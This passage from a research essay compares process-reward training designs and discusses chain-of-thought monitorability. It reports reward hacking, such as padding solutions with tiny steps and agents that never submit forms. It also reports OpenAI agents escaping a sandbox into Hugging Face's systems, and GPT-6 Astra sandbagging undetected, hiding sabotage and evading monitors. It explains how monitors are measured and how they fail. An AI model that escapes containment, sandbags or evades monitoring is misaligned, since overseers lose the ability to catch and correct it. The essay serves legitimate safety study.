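Ordinary GRPO already supervises some steps. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (2025) proves that when several attempts share an opening, outcome rewards alone credit the opening according to how those attempts turn out. But an unusual opening may appear in only one attempt, and then GRPO penalizes it for later mistakes.

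The table gives average accuracy on eight mathematics benchmarks, most of them from competitions. Liu's team used the mixed reward, an earlier design, as a baseline. It applies to every attempt and equals 0.8 times the average step score, plus 0.2 if the answer is right.

| Model | Outcome only (GRPO) | Mixed reward | VPPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 33.7% | 31.8% | 35.4% |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 36.6% | 35.2% | 38.0% |
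| Qwen3-4B | 42.9% | 39.8% | 44.8% |

VPPO scored 1.4 to 1.9 points higher than GRPO. A little of this gain came from not dividing by the standard deviation, since GRPO without that division scored 34.0%, 37.0% and 43.3%. The mixed reward did worse than using no step scores. In the group of four, it would give 0.44 to the unfamiliar solution and 0.64 to the tidy failure. This may partly explain the worse result, but the experiment did not test the cause.

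The model also learned to exploit VPPO. When the reward covered the whole valid opening, the model split its work into many tiny steps so that more of the text came before the first error. It wrote 26 steps for a short question about inverse functions. Liu's team then stopped rewarding the end of the opening, for as many tokens as the problem statement contains. The model trained this way answered the same question in four steps, and average accuracy for Qwen3-4B-Base rose from 34.4% to 35.4%.

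### When every attempt fails

Step credit can help most on problems where every attempt fails. The outcome rewards are then all zero, which makes GRPO's advantages zero, so the model learns nothing from the outcomes. If a model solves a problem 5% of the time, all eight attempts in a group will fail about two-thirds of the time.

VPPO still learns from a group in which every attempt fails. For example, the valid openings of four failed attempts might make up 60%, 40%, 40% and 20% of their text. If the openings get a credit of 0.5 and the rest gets 0, the average credit is 0.2. Subtracting that average gives the openings +0.3 and the rest −0.2.

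Failed attempts often contain useful work. In a sample of 3,000 failed attempts, Liu and colleagues found that 88% had at least one correct step, and that the valid opening made up 34% of the steps on average. They then tested whether continuing from these openings helped on the 30 problems of AIME 2025. A model attempted each problem 32 times, then continued 32 times from the valid opening of each failed attempt. On 8 problems, all the original attempts had failed but at least one continuation reached the right answer. The opposite happened on only one problem.

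That comparison favours the openings, because 32 openings with 32 continuations each give the model up to 1,024 tries, while the original attempts gave it only 32. A model with a 0.5% chance of success per try would fail all 32 tries about 85% of the time, but would almost certainly succeed at least once in 1,024. A fairer control would give the model 1,024 fresh attempts.

Liu and colleagues also prove that step credit can greatly reduce the number of attempts a model needs in a simplified setting. A solution consists of H choices, each between two steps, and only one sequence is correct. With H = 20, a model that chooses at random finds the whole sequence about once in a million attempts, and outcome rewards provide no signal until it does. With step credit, it can learn the first choice from the half of its attempts that get it right, then the second, and so on. The number of attempts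 needed then grows only slightly faster than H, instead of exponentially. But the proof assumes a judge that always recognises the correct steps. If the judge rejected one of them as unfamiliar, the model would get no credit for that step until it happened to complete the solution.

Agrawal, Liu and Huang (2026), in *VeriGate*, restrict step scores to groups in which every attempt fails. In a mixed group, training is ordinary GRPO. If every attempt succeeds, the PRM stays off. If every attempt fails, each step gets credit for its own score and all later ones:

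cᵢⱼ = rᵢⱼ + rᵢ,ⱼ₊₁ + … + rᵢ,S

Aᵢⱼ = (cᵢⱼ − mean of c) / (standard deviation of c),

where rᵢⱼ is the PRM's score for step j of attempt i, S is the attempt's last step, and the mean and standard deviation cover every step in the group.

Agrawal and colleagues tested this restriction, or gate, by removing it and using step scores alone on every problem. The table gives a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks, calculated from the published results.

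| Training reward | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Outcome only, GRPO | 24.8% |
| Outcome only, Dr. GRPO (a corrected version) | 26.6% |
| Product of step scores, on every problem | 10.0% |
| Product of step scores, only when every attempt fails | 26.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, on every problem | 21.7% |
| VeriGate's step credit, only when every attempt fails | 27.8% |

The gate made a large difference, particularly for the product of step scores. The gain over outcome-only training was much smaller: 3 points over GRPO and about 1 point over Dr. GRPO. The paper's headline figure of 20% is an average of relative improvements. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the reported improvement is 12%, but average accuracy rose only from 42.0% to 43.6%. One extra AIME problem out of 30 counted as a 50% improvement.

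### The judge takes over on the hardest problems

With the gate, the judge affects training only on problems the model never solves, where its scores alone guide the training. These may be the problems that most need an unfamiliar method. Before training, every attempt by Agrawal's smaller model failed on 46% of MATH problems and 83% of problems in DAPO-MATH, a harder set. The same researchers found that PRM scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH, but that many correct DAPO-MATH solutions got low scores. On a set like DAPO-MATH, the PRM would therefore control most of the training while often giving correct solutions low scores.

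Liu and colleagues tested how accurately their PRM finds the first error in failed solutions from *ProcessBench*. It found the right step 63% of the time, flagged an earlier step 25% of the time and a later one 7% of the time, and found no error in the remaining cases. They regard early flags as harmless because no wrong step earns a reward. When some attempts in a group succeed, early flags also do little harm to valid but unfamiliar steps, since ordinary GRPO would have penalised the whole failed attempt anyway. But when every attempt fails, an early flag makes the model less likely to repeat a valid step, whereas outcome rewards would have left that step's probability unchanged.

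In the VPPO example, a valid unfamiliar step gets +0.3 if the PRM accepts everything up to and including it, and −0.2 otherwise. The step therefore gains on average if the PRM does so more than 40% of the time. This threshold equals the average share of a failed attempt that the PRM accepts, so it would be about 34% in Liu's sample. An imperfect PRM can therefore help an unfamiliar method survive until it first succeeds, if it accepts the method's steps often enough.

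A false rejection affects more steps in VeriGate. If a valid step gets 0.2 instead of 0.8, the credit c of that step and every earlier step falls by 0.6. Agrawal and colleagues prove that adding the same constant to every c leaves the advantages unchanged, which blocks one kind of reward hacking. The proof does not cover adding a constant to every step score, which would raise c most for the early steps of long attempts.

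A second PRM, Math-Shepherd's, also scored the trained models' reasoning. The average score was 0.14 for the VeriGate model and 0.03 for a model trained on the product of step scores, although the PRM used in training had scored the product-trained model much higher. This suggests that the VeriGate model learned fewer tricks that work only on one PRM. But both models got fewer than 2% of the answers right in this comparison, so the reasoning that scored higher did not solve more problems.

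### Keeping outcomes dominant

A gate is not the only way to put the answer check first. Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, keep step scores in every group but adjust them among the wrong attempts. Their method, PROGRS, calculates

A = (outcome − group mean) / (standard deviation) + λS̃,

where S̃ is the raw step score S for a correct attempt, and S minus the average step score of the group's wrong attempts for a wrong one. The weight λ sets how much the step scores matter.

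One of the paper's examples shows what the adjustment is for. A model had to find the maximum of (wx + xy + yz) / (w² + x² + y² + z²) for positive numbers. It assumed all four numbers were equal and answered 3/4, but the maximum is (1 + √5)/4, or about 0.81. The reasoning was tidy and scored 0.736. Subtracting 0.643, the average score of the wrong attempts in its group, reduced its bonus to 0.093.

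In the group of four, with λ = 1, the advantages are +1.9 for the familiar solution, +1.3 for the unfamiliar one, −0.7 for the tidy failure and −1.3 for the other failure. The unfamiliar solution scores far above either failure, but training reinforces the familiar one more. If all the attempts are correct, the outcome part is zero and only the step scores remain. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues tried adjusting the scores of correct attempts too, but this reduced performance in preliminary experiments.

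PROGRS also lowers the score when the PRM's confidence changes abruptly within a block of three steps, as it would if one unfamiliar step appeared among familiar ones. Under the paper's formula, a block with scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9 averages 0.7 but counts as only 0.47, less than a block of three mediocre steps at 0.5 each. The penalty still raised accuracy on the 500 MATH test problems from 71.8% to 74.9%, so on ordinary problems it seems to remove more noise than good work.

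DAPO, an outcome-only method that used twice as many attempts per problem, reached 69.7% on the same test. PROGRS without the adjustment for wrong attempts reached only 67.8%, so raw step scores again did more harm than good. The AIME results were too noisy to show much. With a 7-billion-parameter model, PROGRS led on MATH (81.5% against 77.3%), but an outcome-only version did better on the AMC, another school competition (66.0% against 57.0%).

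### Step scores in every reward

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, mix step scores into the reward of every attempt, right or wrong. The reward combines format, accuracy and step quality in the ratio 1:4:3. To get one number from the step scores p₁, …, pₙ, Step-GRPO calculates

r = [1 / (n ln(n + e))] × Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ pⱼ,

where the weights wᵢⱼ for each i add up to 1 and are proportional to exp(QᵢQⱼ/0.3). Here Qⱼ is the step's score plus a bonus that shrinks from 1 for the first step to 0.71 for the second and 0.58 for the third. Steps with high scores, and early steps, therefore count most.

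The weighted average barely penalises a single low-scoring step, whether that step is merely unfamiliar or a real mistake. For scores of 0.9, 0.3 and 0.9, it is 0.89, compared with a plain average of 0.7, a minimum of 0.3 and a product of 0.24. The factor ln(n + e) also penalises length, so a 20-step solution earns about 19% less for step quality than a 10-step one with the same weighted average. A method that takes longer to explain would therefore lose reward even if the PRM scored every step highly.

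After this training, a model with 1.5 billion parameters solved 36.7% of the AIME 2024 problems, up from 28.7% before it. That is a gain of between two and three problems out of 30. Its solutions were also less than a quarter as long, and training cost an estimated $38. Many of the other models in the comparison were trained on different data, so their scores are weak evidence about the effect of the step reward itself.

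Outside mathematics, step rewards with a fixed weight have led to worse outcomes. *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts* (2026) trained agents to edit videos, with a judge that scored each turn. When the judge's scores had a fixed weight, the step reward kept rising while the outcome reward fell, and the agents ran out of room before delivering a result in 44.1% of attempts, against 0.3% with outcome rewards alone. When the researchers then reduced the weight to zero between the 20th and 30th training updates, average results on three kinds of task were about the same as with outcome rewards alone (0.568 against 0.559). On a fourth kind, the agents improved on the untrained model by 0.141, compared with 0.050 with outcome rewards alone.

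Such a schedule could suit unfamiliar methods if they survive the early phase. If the judge suppresses a method in the first 20 updates, the model may then use it too rarely for the outcome reward to reinforce it.

### What the designs give up

All these designs need an outcome that someone can check. For a long-term business plan, the outcome may arrive too late to train on, so the developer has to rely on a judge's forecast, as MONA does for rewards beyond its first M steps. *ScalePRM* (2025) explores using a PRM's verdicts as the reward, without reference answers. This extends step supervision to more tasks, but the PRM's blind spots again affect every attempt. *PRPO* (2026) argues that even perfectly estimated step rewards are unsafe on their own when training compares each one with the average, because fluctuations between steps give the model conflicting signals.

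Ignoring the judge when the answer is right also rewards bad reasoning that reaches a right answer, as potential-based shaping does. If the attempt with a step score of 0.3 in the group of four had succeeded through two errors that cancel, it would still get +0.375. VeriGate has this weakness in any group with at least one success, where it does not reward the chain of thought.

Models reach right answers through wrong reasoning often enough to affect training. Lightman and colleagues trained small reward models on one label per solution, either from an automatic check of the final answer or from their large process reward model (PRM). The PRM's labels produced noticeably better reward models, probably because the PRM could reject solutions that reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. They thought the MATH dataset might exaggerate the problem.

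*ReCode* (2025), a method for training models to write programs, makes the opposite choice and counts the quality of the reasoning only when the program works. The judge can then penalise a working program that rests on poor reasoning, and a failing program earns nothing for tidy reasoning. But working programs with unfamiliar solutions are no longer protected from the judge. If every program in a group works, the judge's scores determine which ones training encourages.

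Rewarding steps only in successful attempts also gives an agent nothing to learn from until it first succeeds. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning in practice, describes agents that earned separate rewards for steps on a website and learned to keep filling in fields without submitting the form. Making those rewards depend on success stopped this, but left no signal at the start of training, when every attempt failed. The guide recommends rewarding verified progress, and giving rewards for safety and correct structure even when an attempt fails.

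A developer could also penalise a correct answer only when a second model confirms a specific error in the reasoning, as OSVerify's validator does. An unfamiliar method that reached the correct answer would then keep its full reward unless the second model confirmed a specific error in it. None of the designs described here includes such a check.

### Benchmark accuracy and unfamiliar methods

Nobody seems to have tested these designs on unfamiliar methods. The experiments with VPPO, VeriGate, PROGRS and Step-GRPO measured accuracy on standard mathematics problems, which usually have a conventional solution. VPPO, VeriGate and PROGRS also used process reward models built on the same Qwen model, so their results are not independent evidence about how judges treat unusual work.

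Liu and colleagues come closest to testing whether such rewards limit unfamiliar reasoning, because they measured how many AIME problems a model solves at least once in 128 attempts. VPPO, which credits valid openings, beat GRPO on all three models, by 3.5, 6.6 and 2.5 points. This suggests that crediting valid openings does not narrow what a model can solve, and may widen it. The results don't show whether the extra solutions used different methods.

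One example in the VPPO paper does involve two methods for the same problem, finding the limit of (eˣ − cos x − x)/x² as x approaches 0. One attempt correctly found 1 by differentiating the top and bottom twice. Another replaced eˣ and cos x with their series expansions, which also works, but added the terms wrongly and got 3/2. GRPO would discourage the whole second attempt, whereas VPPO gives credit to its first four steps, so the model is more likely to keep using the series method. Series expansions are standard in calculus textbooks, though, and a PRM's training data would have included many of them.

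For a direct test, experts could sort failed attempts at hard problems by method and mark the first true error in each. Researchers could then compare how often the PRM flags valid steps as errors in common and rare methods. If the PRM accepts valid steps from rare methods less often than the break-even rate, VPPO will suppress those methods on problems the model can't yet solve.

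## What readable steps are worth to an overseer

A model trained on step labels may lose some of its best methods. A developer might still accept that loss, because an overseer who can follow the model's steps may catch a mistake before anyone acts on it. Readable steps also give developers something to train on when results arrive late or never, and they reduce a model's incentive to game a measure of results.

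### Early warnings and late outcomes

In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped their sandbox, a closed environment for training and testing, and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI later replayed the recorded activity through an expanded monitoring system, which uses other models to read the agents' reasoning and tool use. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the system in the replay raised an alarm about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the break-in. The replay overstates the system's performance because OpenAI expanded the system knowing what had happened. The system also inspects the agents' internal activity, so the result doesn't show how much the written reasoning contributed.

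The argument about late outcomes comes from Ought, which warned in a 2022 essay that, without process supervision, AI will improve fastest at whatever gives quick feedback. Developers can easily collect data on what keeps people watching videos, but not on what a vaccine policy does over several decades. Ought proposes breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense alone. To find out whether iron supplements would help someone, a system might clarify the question, search for studies, discard irrelevant or badly designed ones, and combine the rest. A person can judge each step without waiting to see whether the supplements work.

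The essay also describes three ways to build an adviser for business decisions. An outcome-based adviser learns from returns, so it favours actions that look good in hindsight. A process-based adviser imitates actions that a supervisor judges to be good in advance, after evaluating them thoroughly with AI tools. A mixed version uses predicted long-term results to choose between actions that look equally good to the supervisor. It recovers some of the benefit of outcome data but, like MONA, would miss an excellent action that the supervisor didn't foresee.

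Ought also expected capable systems to game outcome measures by tampering with sensors or corrupting institutions if that is easier than doing the work. Step labels weaken this incentive, but a model can game the labels too.

One reader of the essay doubted that complex process-based systems are easier to make safe. The reader argued that if a developer has trained a system for a known outcome in a known environment, its failures may be easier to predict than those of thousands of lines of human-written code. The reader suggested that people should perhaps spend their limited time specifying the outcome better. This is a good objection when someone can state and test the outcome, but it doesn't help with a forecast for the next thirty years.

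### How much a chain of thought reveals

An overseer who reads a chain of thought usually wants to know something specific, such as whether the model cheated. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict such properties of a model's behaviour. The monitor is usually another model.

Monitoring can fail because the text leaves out relevant information or because the monitor can't understand it. But the text can omit facts the monitor already knows without harm. Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, give the example of a model that does a long multiplication without writing down that 2 × 2 = 4.

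OpenAI built 13 evaluations of three types.

| Type | What the researchers do | What the monitor has to find |
|---|---|---|
| Intervention | Change the task, for example by adding a hint | Signs that the change affected the model's behaviour |
| Process | Choose a problem with few valid solutions and have experts list them | Which steps the model took |
| Outcome property | Choose a task where they can measure a property of the output, such as cheating | Whether the output has that property |

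The process evaluations need experts who can list the valid solutions in advance, so they can't measure how well a monitor would follow a method the experts had not thought of.

In its standard form, the evaluation score g-mean² is the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. A monitor that catches 80% of cheating and clears 90% of honest work scores 0.72. One that flags everything scores 0, and one that flags cases by coin toss scores 0.25.

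The December 2025 results were mostly encouraging. Monitors that read the chain of thought did much better in almost every setting than monitors that saw only actions and answers. Models that reasoned for longer were easier to monitor, and two large reinforcement learning runs did not materially reduce monitorability. However, monitorability was very low in a test of whether models reveal that they are telling users what they want to hear. Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025) also gave frontier models high scores in *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* for reasoning that a person can follow and that includes everything a person would need to reach the same output. They caution that their method does not test models that are trying to evade a monitor.

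OpenAI also found that developers can make models easier to monitor by using more computing. A larger model computes more for each token, so it can do more of its thinking without writing it down. A developer can instead run a smaller model for longer and get more informative text, with capability similar to that of a large model at low reasoning effort. OpenAI calls the extra computing a "monitorability tax". Using the same computing to let the large model reason for longer would have given slightly better results, but they would have been harder to monitor. OpenAI trained each model only once and tested them on mathematics, science and coding, so the size of the tax elsewhere is uncertain. This approach does not involve marking down any method, although a smaller model may lack methods that a larger one has.

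### The decline in 2026

GPT-6 Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade monitoring, it could underperform on purpose without being detected and could sometimes hide sabotage. OpenAI found no sign that Astra hid messages in ordinary-looking text.

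*Astra is hard to monitor* quotes Astra's system card, the safety document OpenAI published with the model, as reporting that monitorability decreased in the standard evaluations as well as in tests that encouraged evasion. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the same document as saying that monitorability was significantly lower "across most output token lengths".

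Small samples can produce a false decline in a monitor's score. Guan and colleagues describe one in a test where a hint encourages the model to underperform. They ran each problem 30 times with the hint and 30 times without, and kept the problems where underperformance seemed more common with it. Late in training, the hint had almost no effect, but chance still made it appear to work on many problems, so the monitor was marked down for missing misbehaviour that had not happened. The researchers now use some of the runs to choose problems and the others to score the monitor. With this method, too few problems qualified late in training for them to report a score. Astra's decline is harder to explain in this way because it appears so widely.

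OpenAI describes Astra as better aligned than Sol, partly because it received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour in a simulation of more than 54,000 coding tasks. If those flags depended on what the models wrote in their reasoning, Astra could have received fewer partly because it revealed less there. The alignment comparison would then depend partly on how easily each model can be monitored.

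The trend may continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that models that predict text better can solve more problems without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can also give models more control over their chain of thought. These are imperfect proxies, but OpenAI concludes from them that monitoring will become harder as models become more intelligent. In November, thezvi's blog post *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* quoted OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra is better than GPT-6 Astra at evading chain-of-thought monitoring in some tests.

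More text can make a monitor worse. Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026) reports a simulation by the UK's AI Security Institute in which GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. The monitor missed 19% of violations when it saw only the actions, and 51% when it also read the full chain of thought. OpenAI's system card gives neither the number of cases nor an explanation. The other model's justifications may have misled the monitor, and the institute warns that models from the same family can share blind spots. In other experiments, reading the reasoning helped, so this one result should not count against monitoring in general. But it does mean that developers have to measure how much readable text helps for each combination of model and monitor.

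### Two uses for one text

A chain of thought is informative partly because developers do not reward it for how it looks. A model that gains nothing by hiding a plan to cheat may write the plan down. Rewarding the chain of thought can make it look more acceptable without changing what the model does. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes a safety card describing a small Google training run of this kind, in which the share of reward hacks that the model left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

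Some developers therefore keep the model's reasoning away from whatever sets the reward. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) gives guidelines for the safety documents that OpenAI thinks every frontier reinforcement learning run should require. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, one guideline is that automated graders should not see the model's step-by-step reasoning.

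OpenAI accidentally let graders read chains of thought during some of the training for its recent models. OpenAI argues that the accident did not damage monitorability, and Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* mostly agrees with its analysis. A limited amount of grading may therefore do little harm. Even when graders can't see the text, a limit on length still encourages a model to write down less of its reasoning.

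Process supervision of the chain of thought does what this guideline forbids. The conflict is probably mild when labelers judge only whether a line of algebra is correct. It is more serious when an agent writes that it will disable a test and a labeler marks that step as unacceptable. The agent may learn not to disable tests, or it may learn to disable them without saying so, in which case the overseer loses the warning.

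A developer can reduce the conflict by labelling a text other than the reasoning, such as a finished proof or plan. The separate translator that Kirchner's team suggested works this way, and MONA's approval can too. Monitors could still read the reasoning, but nothing would train the model to make it valid or easy to follow.

In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Bakker and Anwar (2026) propose a reward that increases with the mutual information between the chain of thought and the model's output, which measures how much the reasoning reduces uncertainty about the output. The reward does not depend on whether the reasoning looks acceptable, and it needs neither labels nor a monitor. They tested it on three models whose reasoning had become less monitorable, for example because training had compressed it, and monitorability improved in all three.

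This reward would suit unfamiliar methods, because no labeler has to recognise them. But reasoning that predicts the output could still be hard for people to follow. It could also be invalid, since a chain of thought that consistently leads to the same wrong answer predicts that answer well.

### When the tax is worth paying

The choice comes down to comparing the capability lost with the harm avoided. Let V be the value of the lost capability, p the chance of a serious error, d the increase in the chance of catching that error in time, and H the harm it would do. Readable steps are worth having if

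V < p × d × H.

Any estimate of what readable steps are worth should also account for the computing needed to read them. *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (Help Net Security, 2026) gives an estimate that OpenAI's expanded monitoring adds 20% to the computing used by the activity it monitors.

The table applies the rule to two hypothetical tasks and leaves out the cost of monitoring. In one, a model writes 10,000 small programs, and good automatic tests catch nearly all the faulty ones. In the other, it draws up a flood-defence plan for a city, and decades may pass before anyone knows whether the plan works.

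| | 10,000 small programs | Flood-defence plan |
|---|---|---|
| Capability lost (V) | 500 fewer working programs, worth $2 each: $1,000 | 5% of a $100 million benefit: $5 million |
| Serious errors that other checks miss (p) | 20 programs | 4% chance |
| Harm from each (H) | $10 | $1 billion |
| Increase in the chance of catching one (d) | 50 percentage points | 40 percentage points |
| Expected harm avoided | $100 | $16 million |

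Readable steps are not worth their cost for the programs, because they would save only $200 even if they exposed all 20 errors. For the flood plan, they avoid more than three times as much harm as they cost, and they would be worth having if they raised the chance of catching an error by more than 12.5 percentage points.

The second result depends on numbers that are hard to estimate. If the chance of a serious error were 1% instead of 4%, the expected saving would fall to $4 million and the developer should choose the more capable model. Readable steps could also reduce detection, in which case they would not be worth paying for. In the British simulation, access to the chain of thought lowered the share of violations caught by 32 percentage points.

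Estimates of how much capability is lost under process supervision also differ widely. In Lightman's experiments capability rose, while Byrnes fears that an advanced AI might achieve nothing significant. An estimate should count only work that the overseer would have used, or it will overstate the loss. For example, a model might have produced a flood plan twice as valuable as the readable one, but by reasoning that no engineer could follow or test. If the city would never have built that plan, its absence is no loss.

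OpenAI found that asking a model follow-up questions, such as whether it had used a hint, made its behaviour easier to monitor, especially when its initial reasoning was brief. An overseer can reserve these questions for suspicious cases and those where an error would do the most harm, rather than use the extra computing on every task. These results are preliminary, and the method cannot restore a capability that training has already removed.

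### Competition between developers

A developer may reject readable steps even when their total benefit to everyone exceeds their cost. If the company that sells the flood plan would bear only 10% of the harm from a failure, readable steps would save it an expected $1.6 million, less than the $5 million of lost value. It would also lose customers to rivals with better-performing plans. If eight of ten cities switched to a rival whose plans nobody can follow, readable steps would protect only the remaining two.

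Ought expected this kind of pressure to favour outcome training. A developer can start with parts that people understand, measure the overall result and adjust all the parts together. This nearly always improves the measured result, but the parts gradually lose their separate meanings, and the change is hard to reverse. Computer vision and language processing both began with more structured systems and then abandoned them for models trained end to end.

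Ought's essay suggests that process-based systems might also entrench themselves. If one part proposed a change that improved results but made the system harder to understand, another part could reject it. Ought concedes that this would be a weaker force. A commenter asked why a company under pressure to improve its results would keep such a rule, and thought cost was more likely to keep systems readable. For example, the maker of a robotic arm might find it cheaper to combine a general vision model with a general control model than to train one network for that arm. The description of objects passed between the two models would then stay readable for commercial reasons, at least while training costs more than running the models.

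Similar pressure now affects model design. Astra uses a looped transformer, which passes its internal state through the same layers repeatedly so it can do more reasoning before it writes a token. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra's reasoning than about rivals copying the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read a model's reasoning steps. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who runs the AI Futures Project, urged the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to lead work on an industry standard.

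Pachocki has since proposed one kind of standard, based on how well models predict text. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*, he wants developers to agree on limits on this measure and not to cross a limit until monitoring has reached a milestone, such as a successor to chain-of-thought monitors. He published OpenAI's own figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, although he acknowledged that they would help competitors. Many people in the AI industry called in 2026 for frontier development to slow down. But Westover (2026) warns in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now* that pressure to continue could turn safety reviews into a formality.

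Ought predicted that trouble with early advanced systems would lead people to choose process supervision for the most important uses, if the methods were ready. OpenAI's response to the Hugging Face incident fits only part of that prediction. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that new safety requirements have slowed its releases and that it held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The company did accept delays for safety, but it put much of that effort into containment and monitoring, and it still released Astra after finding that the model's reasoning had become less informative.

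An agreement that bound every developer would remove the commercial penalty for being the first to require readable steps, but it would not change how much of the harm each developer bears. In the flood example, even a company with no rivals would choose the less readable plan unless it had to bear more than about 31% of the losses from a failure.
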